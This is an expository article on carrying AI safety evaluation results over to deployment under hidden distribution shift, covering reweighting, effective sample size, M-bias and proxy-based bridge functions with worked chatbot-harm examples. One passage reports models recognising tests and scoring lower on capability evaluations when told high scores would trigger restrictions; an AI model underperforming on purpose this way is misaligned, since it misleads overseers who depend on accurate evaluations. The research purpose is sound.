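# Carrying AI safety evaluation results over to deployment when some causes of distribution shift are unmeasured

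## From a test result to a deployment rate

Developers and outside evaluators run safety evaluations to find out how often an AI system does something harmful. For the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, they usually assemble a set of prompts or conversations, let the model respond, and count the responses that a person or an automatic grader marks as misbehavior. This gives the rate of misbehavior in the test conversations. Whoever decides on a release needs the rate in the conversations that will follow it, and estimating that from the test rate requires assumptions about how the two sets of conversations differ. Statisticians call this step transport. Much of the work on it comes from medicine, where the patients in a trial often differ from those a health service treats. Transport is hardest when an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome differs between test and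 deployment.

Take a chatbot and all its conversations on one topic, say health advice. With ordinary users, 2% of chats end in harm. With users in acute distress, 12% do. Distressed users make up 10% of the test and will make up 40% of deployment. The test therefore shows

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 12% = 3%,

while the deployment rate will be

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 12% = 6%.

The developer has set a release limit of 5%. Because the test gave 3%, it releases the system. This is a mistake, even though nobody measured anything wrongly. A bigger test would not have helped, because a million chats drawn in the same way would only have given a more precise estimate of the same 3% rate.

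P is the test distribution, which covers the users, inputs and conditions in which the evaluator ran the system. Q is the deployment distribution, which covers the users, inputs and conditions it will meet in deployment. Y is the outcome, 1 if a chat ends in harm and 0 if not. The evaluator knows Y in the test but cannot know it in deployment before release. X is whatever the evaluator measured, here only the topic, and U is the user's distress, which is missing from the records. Transporting the result means inferring Q(Y = 1), the share of deployment chats that end in harm, from the test results, stated assumptions, and whatever the developer can observe in deployment, such as traffic to an earlier model.

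The error in the example has a simple form:

Q(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1) = (40% − 10%) × (12% − 2%) = 3 percentage points.

One factor is how much the share of distressed users changes between testing and deployment, and the other is how much distress affects the result. If either were zero, the test result would carry over unchanged. A variable is a shift driver if both factors are nonzero, and U is an unmeasured shift driver. By the same arithmetic, the system exceeds its 5% limit once distressed users make up more than 30% of the traffic.

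If the test and deployment differed only in their mix of topics, this would be covariate shift, in which the distribution of X changes but the outcome given X does not. The standard remedy is to weight each test case by how common its topic is in deployment. But within the same topic the rate is 3% in the test and 6% in deployment, so reweighting topics cannot close the gap. The example is instead a latent shift, which *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) defines as a change in the distribution of U alone, with everything else, given U, staying the same. Here, that means the rates of 2% and 12% hold in both settings and only the share of distressed users changes. This is a strong assumption. If the distressed users in the test were volunteers with a counselor on call, and those in deployment are alone, 12% is probably too low for the second group.

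Tsai and colleagues also require overlap, or positivity, which means that every kind of user who occurs in deployment must also occur in the test. The example meets this condition, but a test of 1,000 chats would include only about 100 distressed users and about 12 harms among them. The estimate of the deployment rate would depend mostly on those 12 events. If the evaluator had recruited only untroubled volunteers, the test would have shown a harm rate of 2%, and no statistical adjustment could have recovered the 12% rate among distressed users.

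Q is partly a matter of choice, and "3%" is not a claim about deployment until Q is stated. Makers of automated vehicles specify the roads, weather and traffic for which they claim safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats such a specification as part of the safety claim for any deployed AI system, rather than a caveat added later. Specifying Q is harder for open-ended chat than for driving. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that one can always define a probability distribution over all possible inputs without any evidence that it resembles real use. It recommends that regulators require explicit boundaries (tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools, model versions) and evidence connecting the tests to them.

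The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The report attributes this gap to benchmarks that do not measure what they are meant to measure, the weak link between benchmark scores and real behavior, and failure modes that no tester anticipated. In one study it cites, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Distribution shift explains only part of the gap, since a multiple-choice test that a model can pass by shortcuts is a poor measure in any population. But the report also concludes that judging risk requires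 looking at how different users interact with a system and what happens to them, and unmeasured causes of distribution shift can affect both.

### Why a language model's test result can depend on something hidden

There is an argument that a language model ought to be immune. The model computes a probability distribution over responses from its input. Fix the model and the software around it, give it the same complete input twice, and that distribution is the same whether the input came from an evaluator or from a user in distress, because the input is the only channel through which the difference could reach it. Writing I for the complete input and R for the response,

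P(R | I) = Q(R | I).

So covariate shift holds exactly, provided X is the complete input, and the unmeasured driver disappears.

The argument is correct but of limited practical use, because long conversations almost never recur word for word. Evaluators instead compare test and deployment conversations by summaries such as topic, language, length and whether tools were switched on. A user may write that she has not slept for four days, and the model may respond to her distress, but if the record contains only "health advice, English, six turns", the analysis cannot account for that distress.

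The equation covers the response R, but the outcome Y also depends on who reads the response and what that person does next. The equation also covers only a single response to a given input, whereas an agent's later inputs include whatever its tools return, and those results depend on files, accounts and services outside the conversation. Finally, the equation doesn't help with inputs that never occur in the test. Overlap can fail for mundane reasons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts misbehavior by having an unreleased model respond to recorded production conversations. Because of technical limits, the study left out every conversation with a file attachment. Rare failures raise a similar problem even without such filters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will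 probably not show up in a sample of one million.

### The main candidates

The most obvious unmeasured cause is the user, whose intent and vulnerability both affect how much harm a response can do. A nurse, a novelist and someone planning a poisoning can ask about a lethal dose in the same words and get the same response, with very different consequences. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about vulnerability. The researchers collected health and personal finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using questions any user might ask, modeled on Reddit posts. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of hypothetical clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each response for safety on a seven-point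 scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile. For highly vulnerable users, the score of the identical response fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For low vulnerability, the generic score was, if anything, too low.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the model could adapt when users disclosed something about themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the user to the prompt, chosen either by what professionals considered relevant to safety or by what users said they would be likely to disclose. Neither choice fully closed the gap. Nobody acted on the advice, and the team had not formally validated the judge against human raters. They put more trust in the direction of the effect than in its size, but the direction is what matters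 for the running example. The same text can carry a different risk for a different reader, and a transcript does not establish who the reader was.

Tool state is a different kind of driver of distribution shift. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation. Recreating that outside state for a test may be infeasible, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues also say that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behavior, so a test environment in which every service responds promptly leaves out some of the conditions under which the agent misbehaves.

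The argument for immunity assumes a fixed system, so hidden system changes undermine it. Users interact with a model plus a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), filters, tools and sampling software, and developers adjust these after release. When Williams and colleagues compared misbehavior rates from week to week within a single deployment, they could not separate the effects of drift in usage from those of system prompt updates and other adjustments. They also suspect that using a different sampling pipeline caused much of the mismatch between their simulated environment and production. An outside evaluator can hardly expect to do better than a developer with full access to its own logs.

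Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The cues are in the input, so a complete record of the input would in principle contain them. They can be as plain as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions. Recognition alone does not show that behavior changes, or by how much. But evaluation awareness is a worse problem for transport than distress is, because the test in the running example includes some distressed users. If every test prompt looks like a test, the evaluation contains no examples of the model operating without recognizing a test, as it mostly will in deployment, and overlap fails completely.

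All four can change together. New tools attract new users, and a new system prompt often accompanies both. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

### An absolute rate or a difference between two models

A developer might want to know a model's absolute misbehavior rate in deployment, to compare it with a limit. Or it might want to know the difference between two models' rates, to decide whether to replace the old model with the new one. The difference is often much easier to carry over from testing to deployment.

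The reason is familiar from medical statistics. In *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal*, Phillippo, Ades and colleagues (2017) distinguish prognostic variables, which affect the outcome, from effect modifiers, which change the difference a treatment makes. Here, the model takes the place of the treatment. To carry over an absolute rate, we have to account for every variable of either kind whose distribution shifts, which they describe as widely accepted to be very hard. To carry over a difference, we only have to account for the effect modifiers. As an illustration, we can suppose that the chatbot in the running example will replace an older model, and consider two possible versions of that older model.

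| | Ordinary users | Distressed users | Test rate | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 2% | 12% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Old model, version A | 4% | 14% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Old model, version B | 3% | 9% | 3.6% | 5.4% |

Against version A, distress adds ten points to the harm rate of both models. It is prognostic but does not change the difference between them, so the new model's harm rate is two points lower in both the test and deployment, whether or not U is measured. Against version B, distress adds ten points for the new model but only six for the old one, and the new model's harm rate is 0.6 points lower in the test but 0.6 points higher in deployment.

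A difference can also be used to estimate an absolute rate. Phillippo and colleagues add the relative effect from a trial to the known outcome of the standard treatment in the target population, and a developer that monitors its current model could do the same. In version A, subtracting two points from the 8% observed in live use gives the correct 6%. In version B, subtracting 0.6 points from 5.4% gives 4.8%, which is under the limit but wrong. The method is reliable only if the hidden driver does not modify the difference, and a developer cannot tell from the test total alone whether it does.

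The choice of scale also matters. Compared with version A, the new model has 40% fewer harms in the test (3 against 5) but only 25% fewer in deployment (6 against 8), while the difference is 2 points in both. Distress is therefore an effect modifier for the ratio but not for the difference. Scale matters too when the drivers are unobserved and the analyst has only indirect signs of them. *Proximal indirect comparison* (Su, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2024) finds that estimating an absolute mean may then require a much larger set of these signs than estimating a difference. Because a release limit is stated as an absolute rate, the analyst usually needs the harder estimate.

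### Two meanings of "proxy"

The indirect signs just mentioned go by the name of proxies, and evaluators of AI systems already use that word for something else.

In statistics, a proxy is a noisy sign of a hidden driver. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a patient's clinical history, which can stand in for unrecorded demographic differences between hospitals. For the chatbot, a proxy might be an automatic flag for distressed language that is wrong fairly often but is more likely to be raised when the user is in distress. Su and colleagues use two proxies. An adjustment proxy, W, stands in for U when predicting the outcome and must be available in both the test and deployment. A reweighting proxy, Z, stands in for U in the weights and is needed only in the test. Bridge functions turn these proxies into a deployment rate.

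In AI evaluation, a proxy is more often a substitute for the outcome. In the vulnerability experiment above, for example, a judge model's rating stands in for actual harm to a user. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses "proxy tasks", which evaluators give a model instead of a dangerous task such as designing a weapon. A model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the model could not do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps defend that assumption where the threat is human misuse, but see no clear way to defend it for AI systems acting on their own. "Surrogate outcome" is a clearer name for such a substitute. Surrogates can also shift between settings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that human raters in a laboratory may differ from those in the target setting, and that a trait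 such as English proficiency can affect both who drops out of a rating study and how they rate.

Solving one problem does not solve the other. If the evaluator in the running example measured harm perfectly, the test would still show 3%, because a better measure does not correct for who was in the test. If the evaluator instead had a perfect record of distress in both settings but a judge that missed half of all harms, the estimated rates would be 1% and 6% for the two groups. The correctly weighted deployment estimate would then be 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 6% = 3%, and the system would again pass a limit it should fail.

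## Reweighting test results on measured variables

The standard correction for a test with the wrong mix of cases is to count some cases more heavily than others. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates why this matters with a bridge that alternates safe 2-meter spans with unsafe 8-meter spans. An engineer who averages over the spans gets 5 meters. But a person walking across takes 80% of their steps on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. To get the walker's average from the engineer's data, we give each long span a weight of 1.6, because long spans make up 80% of the steps but only 50% of the spans. Each short span gets a weight of 0.4 for the same reason, since short spans make up 20% of the steps and 50% of the spans.

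### Why the weighted average equals the deployment rate

In a safety test, the importance weight of a case with measured variables x is

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

the share of such cases in deployment divided by their share in the test. Write E_P and E_Q for averages over the test and deployment distributions, so that E_Q[Y] is the deployment rate. Summing over all values of x gives

E_Q[Y] = Σ Q(x) Q(Y = 1 | x) = Σ Q(x) P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(x) w(x) P(Y = 1 | x) = E_P[wY].

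The derivation needs two conditions. Replacing Q(Y = 1 | x) with P(Y = 1 | x) requires the outcome to be stable, meaning that cases with the same measured values have the same harm rate in both settings. Dividing by P(x) requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case that occurs in deployment also occurs in the test. If some kind of case occurs only in deployment, the test has no data on its harm rate, so any rate assigned to it is an assumption. The weighted average implicitly sets that rate to zero. Analysts usually rescale the weights to average 1, which instead sets it to the average rate of the other cases.

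When both conditions hold, the method works perfectly. Suppose the evaluator in the running example had recorded distress. Distressed users are 10% of the test and 40% of deployment, so their chats get a weight of 4, and the chats of ordinary users get 60/90, or two thirds. The weighted test rate is

0.10 × 4 × 12% + 0.90 × 2/3 × 2% = 4.8% + 1.2% = 6%,

which is the correct answer. The calculation uses no outcomes from deployment, only the measured variables.

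### Estimating the weights

With one or two yes-or-no variables, the analyst can count cases and divide. With many variables, or with text, this becomes impractical. The obvious approach is to estimate P(x) and Q(x) separately and take the ratio, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* points out that estimating a density is itself a hard problem, so this tends to work badly. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell test cases from deployment cases. The analyst pools the two samples, labels each case by its origin, and fits a model that outputs c(x), the probability that a case with measured values x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

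w(x) = (n_P / n_Q) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)),

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of test and deployment cases in the pool.

For example, suppose the automatic flag for distressed language, W, fires for 80% of distressed users and 20% of ordinary ones. Distressed users account for 10% of test chats and 40% of deployment chats, so the flag fires for 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26% of test chats and 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 20% = 44% of deployment chats. In a pool of 1,000 test chats and 10,000 deployment chats, 260 and 4,400 carry the flag. A good classifier would give a flagged chat odds of 4,400 to 260, or 16.9, of coming from deployment. Multiplying by 1,000/10,000 to correct for the different numbers of chats gives a weight of 1.69, the same as dividing 44% by 26%.

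A classifier that separates the test and deployment samples too well is a bad sign. If every deployment log carries a new version number, the classifier can identify deployment cases from that alone, and the two samples don't overlap, even if the number has no effect on harm. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Mandoline* by adding an irrelevant feature to synthetic data that every deployment case had and few test cases did. As the feature became rarer in the test sample, the error of classifier-based weighting grew larger than the gap it was supposed to correct. An analyst therefore has to choose which variables to weight on rather than include everything in the log.

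### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over the test cases. If all N weights are equal, ESS is N. If one case has all the weight, ESS is 1. When the weights average 1, it is approximately N / (1 + Var(w)), where Var(w) is the variance of the weights.

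The effective sample size is meant to be the number of cases drawn directly from deployment that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found that the derivation of the formula relies on several approximations that are hard to justify. In particular, the formula leaves out the outcome, so it gives the same number for a common harm and a very rare one, even though the same weights may estimate the common harm well and the rare one very poorly. Survey statisticians use the same calculation, and *balance* (2023), a software package for weighting survey data, notes that it assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. This assumption is awkward here because reweighting changes the estimate only if the two are correlated. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that the formula also becomes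 unreliable when a few weights are extreme.

### What a noisy flag corrects

Because the chats in the running example all share one topic, weighting on topic leaves the estimate at 3%.

Adding the flag should help, since distressed users are much more likely to trigger it. In the test, 31% of flagged users are distressed, so 5.1% of flagged chats end in harm. Among unflagged chats the figure is 2.3%. Weighting by the deployment shares gives

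0.44 × 5.1% + 0.56 × 2.3% = 3.5%.

The true rate is 6%. Reweighting on the flag raises the estimate from about 3% to 3.5%, which closes only about a sixth of the gap, so the system still appears to meet the 5% limit.

Flagged chats come from distressed users more often in deployment than in the test. Out of 1,000 test chats, 260 are flagged, of which 80 (31%) come from distressed users and 180 are false alarms. Out of 1,000 deployment chats, 440 are flagged, of which 320 (73%) come from distressed users. Weighting multiplies all flagged test chats by 1.69, including the false alarms, so distressed users make up only 15% of the reweighted test, compared with 40% of deployment. The stability condition fails because flagged chats end in harm 5.1% of the time in the test and 9.3% of the time in deployment.

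Even if the flag were right 95% of the time for both groups, the estimate would be 4.8%, and the developer would still release a system that exceeds its limit.

| Test results weighted on | Estimated deployment rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 3.0% | 100% |
| Topic and flag | 3.5% | 86% |
| Topic and distress itself | 6.0% | 50% |

Effective sample size is largest for the least accurate estimate in the table and smallest for the only correct one. A developer with 1,000 test chats would see an effective sample size of about 856 after weighting on the flag and might reasonably conclude that the adjustment had gone well. (A calculation that takes the outcome into account gives about 743, because the flagged chats have both larger weights and more variable outcomes.) The 95% confidence interval, from about 2.2% to 4.8%, is entirely below the limit and does not contain the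 true rate.

None of this is a miscalculation. Effective sample size measures how far the weights vary, and weights based on a poor measurement of distress vary less than weights based on distress itself. A flagged chat gets the average of the weights that flagged test chats ought to have: (80 × 4 + 180 × 2/3) / 260 = 1.69. Averaging smooths out the variation. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, prove the general version. If w* is the ideal weight, based on everything relevant, and w is the weight based only on what the analyst recorded, then

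Var(w*) = Var(w) + Var(w* − w).

In the example, Var(w*) is 1 and Var(w) is 0.168. Because distress has only two values and the flag has no effect on harm except as a sign of distress, the share of the gap that weighting closes equals Var(w)/Var(w*), or 0.168, which is where the "sixth" comes from.

### The leftover error

The same notation gives an exact formula for what remains. The true deployment rate is E_P[w*Y], and the estimate is E_P[wY]. Both sets of weights average 1 in the test, so w* − w averages zero, and

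truth − estimate = E_P[(w* − w)Y] = Cov_P(w* − w, Y).

The error left after reweighting is therefore the covariance, in the test, between the missing part of the weight and the outcome.

| Test chats | Share of test | Weight used (w) | Ideal weight (w*) | Missing part | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, flagged | 8% | 1.69 | 4.00 | +2.31 | 12% |
| Distressed, not flagged | 2% | 0.76 | 4.00 | +3.24 | 12% |
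| Ordinary, flagged | 18% | 1.69 | 0.67 | −1.03 | 2% |
| Ordinary, not flagged | 72% | 0.76 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 2% |

If we multiply the share, missing part and harm rate in each row and add the results, we get 2.5 percentage points, the difference between 6% and 3.5%. The error is large because the chats that need more weight are the ones that end in harm.

*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) derives a similar formula for carrying a treatment's effect from a trial to another population. In this formula, the missing part of the weight causes bias only if it is correlated with the size of the treatment's effect; correlation with the outcome alone is not enough. This fits the earlier comparison of two chatbots, where a hidden driver that raised both models' harm rates equally did not change the difference between them. Huang also shows that only the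 residual imbalance in U matters, which is the difference between the two settings that remains after accounting for the measured variables. In her example, a US job-training program, motivation was a possible hidden driver that nobody recorded. Education and previous earnings probably reflect some of it, so weighting on them removes part of the imbalance.

Hartman and Huang rewrite the covariance as a product of three numbers: the correlation between the missing part and the outcome, the standard deviation of the outcome, and the standard deviation of the missing part. In the example,

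0.16 × 0.171 × 0.912 = 0.025.

A correlation of 0.16, which would not alarm most analysts, is enough here to make a failing system pass. From the test data, an analyst can estimate only the standard deviation of the outcome. The other two numbers in the formula depend on U, but an analyst who can defend limits on them can use the formula to bound the deployment rate.

Election polls let us check reweighted estimates against actual results. Hartman and Huang weighted an October 2020 poll of 770 Michigan voters on age, gender, race, education, party and whether respondents were born-again Christians. Weighting reduced the Democratic lead from 7.25 points to 4.57, and the actual lead was 2.78. In a North Carolina poll of 619 voters, weighting changed a Democratic lead of 0.65 points to a deficit of 0.37, and the actual deficit was 1.35. Both corrections were in the right direction but too small,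 as one would expect if the measured variables were imperfect proxies for something unmeasured. But the weighted estimates had standard errors of about 2.6 points, so chance alone could account for the remaining errors.

### When a measured variable makes things worse

So far, measuring more has only helped. It is tempting to conclude that an evaluator should weight on every variable that might be relevant, and that the worst outcome is an incomplete correction. Su and colleagues warn against this with a diagram in which S is the setting (test or deployment):

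S → X ← U → Y

The setting (test or deployment) and the hidden variable U both affect the measured variable X, but the setting does not affect U. U therefore has the same distribution in testing and deployment, so it does not bias an unweighted comparison. Weighting on X introduces an error that statisticians call M-bias.

This could happen with the chatbot. Suppose that, unlike in the running example, distressed users make up 10% of both the test and deployment. The harm rate is then 3% in both, so no correction is necessary. Suppose the log also records whether a chat is long. Distressed users tend to write longer chats, and the deployed app encourages everyone to keep talking. The share of users with long chats rises from 50% in the test to 90% in deployment among distressed users, and from 10% to 50% among ordinary users. Length itself has no effect on harm.

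Long chats make up 14% of the test and 54% of deployment, so an analyst who weights on length will give long chats much more weight. Distressed users are five times as likely as ordinary users to have a long chat in the test but less than twice as likely in deployment, so they account for 36% of long chats in the test and only 17% in deployment. Reweighting therefore raises the share of distressed users from 10% to 22%, and the estimate from the correct 3% to 4.2%.

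The analyst cannot detect this problem from the data alone. Chat length differs between the two settings and predicts harm in the test, but so does the distress flag in the original example, where weighting on the flag helped. To tell the cases apart, the analyst has to know why each variable differs. The flag became more common because the users changed, while long chats became more common because the app changed. This matters in practice for AI evaluations because the easiest variables to log, such as the number of turns or tool calls, often depend on both the user and the product.

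Weighting can still be useful despite M-bias. Huang concludes that adjusting for some of the relevant variables is usually better than adjusting for none, and Hartman and Huang agree that weighting on variables correlated with the outcome typically reduces error but can increase it. A reasonable policy is to favor variables that describe users before the product could have influenced them, and to give a reason for each variable.

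### From fitting models to weighting slices

Chen and colleagues trace importance weighting to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. In machine learning, the standard reference is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which concerns fitting a model rather than testing one. Shimodaira weighted each training example by how common its input would be where the model would be used. The weights matter when the model is too simple to fit all inputs well, because it then has to fit some at the expense of others. Later researchers used the same weights in cross-validation, which is closer to what a safety evaluator does because it estimates the error of a fitted model.

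Mandoline, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses the evaluator's own knowledge. The evaluator writes short functions that sort cases into "slices", such as text that contains the word "not", and the method weights on the slices instead of the raw data. This avoids weighting on irrelevant features like the version number above. In one test, the researchers increased the share of blurry photographs from 1% in the test set to 30% in the target set. An image classifier's accuracy fell by nearly two points, and weighting on a "blurry" label predicted the new accuracy to within 0.16 points on average. This was an easy case because the evaluator knew what had changed and had a perfect record of it.

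A harder test used sentence pairs, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The target set contained deliberately tricky pairs that share most of their words, and the researchers had to move 1% of it into the test set to create any real overlap between the two. With a single slice for shared words, the estimated accuracy was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for likely negative answers and for sentence structure reduced the error to 6.9 points, and adding one for the model's uncertainty reduced it to 5.9. Adding the output of an ordinary classifier-based method as another slice reduced it to 0.6. Measuring these errors required the correct answers for the target set. A developer does not have those before release, so it cannot tell whether its slices have left an error of 17 points or less than one.

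Mandoline also allows for noisy slices. The evaluator supplies an estimate of how often each slice label is right in each setting, and the method uses it to calculate weights for the true categories. On synthetic data, this worked better than ignoring the noise. In the running example, however, the estimate remains 3.5%. Given perfect information about the flag's accuracy, the method would correctly calculate weights of 4 for distressed users and two thirds for ordinary ones. But it cannot identify which flagged test chats came from distressed users, so it gives each flagged chat the average weight for the group, which is again 1.69.

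*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies reweighting to language models, using scores on existing coding benchmarks to predict scores on new ones. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) extends Huang's formula to results pooled from several studies. It finds that the error comes entirely from the weights that carry the results over to the new population, not from those that combine the studies, provided the hidden variable does not also influence who receives which treatment. By the same reasoning, an evaluator cannot expect to remove the error by pooling several test suites if none of them records whether users are in distress.

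## Using proxies in place of the unmeasured driver

Weighting on the automatic flag for distressed language raised the estimate in the running example from 3% to only 3.5%, although the true deployment rate is 6%. The flag fires for 80% of distressed users and 20% of ordinary ones, and an evaluator who knew those two figures could correct both the share of distressed users and their harm rate for the flag's mistakes. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, credit Greenland and Lash with a matrix method for this. Mandoline used the same two figures but still gave 3.5%, because it corrected only the weights. But an evaluator who doesn't know which users were in distress usually doesn't know how accurate the flag is either. A second noisy sign of distress can make up for this, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the flag's.

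The technique, called proximal causal inference, began as a way to compare treatments when a hidden variable affects both who receives them and how those people fare. Schott (2026), in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*, gives the example of flu vaccination and hospital stays for respiratory disease. Health awareness may affect both but is hard to measure. Medical records do, however, show traumatic injuries, which a flu vaccine cannot prevent, and cancer screenings, which have no effect on infections. Injuries and screenings both depend on health awareness, so researchers can use them together to adjust for it indirectly. Su and colleagues adapt the technique to transport, where the hidden variable differs between two populations.

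### Two signs with unrelated mistakes

Suppose that everyone who takes part in the test answers a sign-up question about poor sleep, and that 70% of distressed users and 30% of ordinary users report it. Their answer is the reweighting proxy, Z. The flag is the adjustment proxy, W. On average, 10,000 test chats would give these counts:

| Signs of distress | Test chats | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep and flag | 1,100 | 78 |
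| Poor sleep only | 2,300 | 60 |
| Flag only | 1,500 | 54 |
| Neither | 5,100 | 108 |

The developer also knows that the flag fires for 44% of deployment chats, perhaps from running it on traffic to an earlier model. Under certain conditions, the developer can recover the 6% rate from the table and that percentage alone.

Two of the conditions, stable harm rates within each group and overlap, are familiar. Su and colleagues add conditions on the proxies that apply among users in the same state of distress (and with the same measured variables X, if any). In the test, Z and W must be unrelated, so that distressed users who sleep badly are no more likely to trigger the flag than those who sleep well. Z must also be unrelated to harm. The flag must fire at the same rates, 80% and 20%, in the test and in deployment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), which uses proxies to estimate long-term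 treatment effects, likewise requires both the proxy and the outcome to carry over from one sample to the other. Su and colleagues say that their proxy conditions cannot in general be tested with data, so the analyst has to defend them case by case.

The proxy W can affect harm directly, for example if a raised flag makes the chatbot display a helpline number, but Z must not. Z has to be measured only in the test, so it can be a question that test participants answer when they sign up.

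### Replacing the harm rates

If distress were on record, the evaluator would multiply each group's harm rate by the group's share of deployment and add the results. The outcome bridge, h(W), stands in for the harm rate. It is a function of the flag whose average within each group equals that group's harm rate:

E_P[h(W) | U] = P(Y = 1 | U).

In the example, this means

0.8 × h(1) + 0.2 × h(0) = 12% for distressed users, and

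0.2 × h(1) + 0.8 × h(0) = 2% for ordinary users.

The solution is h(1) = 0.153 and h(0) = −0.013. These values are not harm rates, so one can be negative. Harm occurs in 5.1% of flagged test chats and 2.3% of unflagged ones, a gap of 2.8 points. The gap in h is larger, at 16.7 points, because harm differs by 10 points between the two groups while the flag's firing rate differs by only 60 points (10 / 0.6 = 16.7).

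The deployment rate follows from h in a few steps:

Q(Y = 1) = Σ Q(u) P(Y = 1 | u), because harm rates within each group are stable,

= Σ Q(u) E_P[h(W) | u], by the definition of h,

= Σ Q(u) E_Q[h(W) | u], because the flag fires at the same rates in both settings,

= E_Q[h(W)].

The last expression averages over deployment chats and involves only the flag. Here it is 0.44 × 0.153 − 0.56 × 0.013 = 6%.

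This leaves the problem of finding h, since the evaluator knows none of the percentages in the two equations that define it. The test totals give only one usable equation, 0.26 × h(1) + 0.74 × h(0) = 3%, for two unknowns. Splitting the test by Z gives two:

E_P[h(W) | Z] = P(Y = 1 | Z).

The 3,400 poor sleepers had 138 harms, and the flag fired for 1,100 of them. The other 6,600 users had 162 harms, and the flag fired for 1,500. Therefore

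1,100 × h(1) + 2,300 × h(0) = 138, and

1,500 × h(1) + 5,100 × h(0) = 162.

The solution is again 0.153 and −0.013, and this time the evaluator needed only the test records to find it.

This works because 21% of the poor sleepers are distressed, compared with 5% of the others. That difference raises both harms and flags among poor sleepers, so comparing the two increases shows how to convert a difference in flag rates into a difference in harm rates. Formally, P(Y = 1 | z) averages the harm rates of the hidden groups with weights P(u | z), because Z has no other connection to harm. E_P[h(W) | z] averages the group values E_P[h(W) | u] with the same weights, because Z is unrelated to the flag's errors. So any function that satisfies the equation given U also satisfies it given Z.

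The evaluator needs the reverse, that a solution to the equation given Z also solves the equation given U. Completeness is meant to ensure this. For discrete variables, Schott defines completeness as the matrix of probabilities P(u | z) having linearly independent rows, one for each hidden group. Z must therefore have at least as many values as there are hidden groups. If poor sleep were equally common among distressed and ordinary users, the two equations would be multiples of each other and have infinitely many solutions.

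### Replacing the weights

The same data can be used in another way. With distress on record, the weights were 4 for distressed users and two thirds for ordinary ones. The weighting bridge, q(Z), is a function of the sleep answer that equals these weights on average:

E_P[q(Z) | U] = Q(U) / P(U).

(Su and colleagues use the odds of belonging to the target population, which differ from this ratio by a constant factor.) In the example,

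0.7 × q(1) + 0.3 × q(0) = 4, and

0.3 × q(1) + 0.7 × q(0) = 2/3,

so q(1) = 6.5 and q(0) = −1.83. Each harm to a poor sleeper counts 6.5 times, and each harm to anyone else counts −1.83 times:

(138 × 6.5 − 162 × 1.83) / 10,000 = 6%.

To see why this is correct, start from the ideal weights:

Suppose the distribution of an unmeasured driver U differs between evaluation (P) and deployment (Q), but the probability of a binary outcome Y given U stays the same. Let Z be a measured proxy for U that is independent of Y given U under P, and suppose a weight function q satisfies E_P[q(Z) | u] = Q(u)/P(u) for every u. The probability that Y = 1 in deployment is then a weighted average over the evaluation distribution: Q(Y = 1) = Σ P(u) × Q(u)/P(u) × P(Y = 1 | u) = Σ P(u) E_P[q(Z) | u] P(Y = 1 | u) = E_P[q(Z)Y].

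The last step combines two separate averages into one, which is legitimate because Z is unrelated to harm among users in the same state.

A negative weight is necessary here because no set of positive weights would work. Even if the evaluator discarded everyone who slept well, only 21% of the remaining users would be distressed, well short of the 40% in deployment. Reaching 40% requires subtracting some of the good sleepers, who are mostly ordinary users. An additional harm to a good sleeper therefore lowers the estimate, and in a small test the estimate could even be negative.

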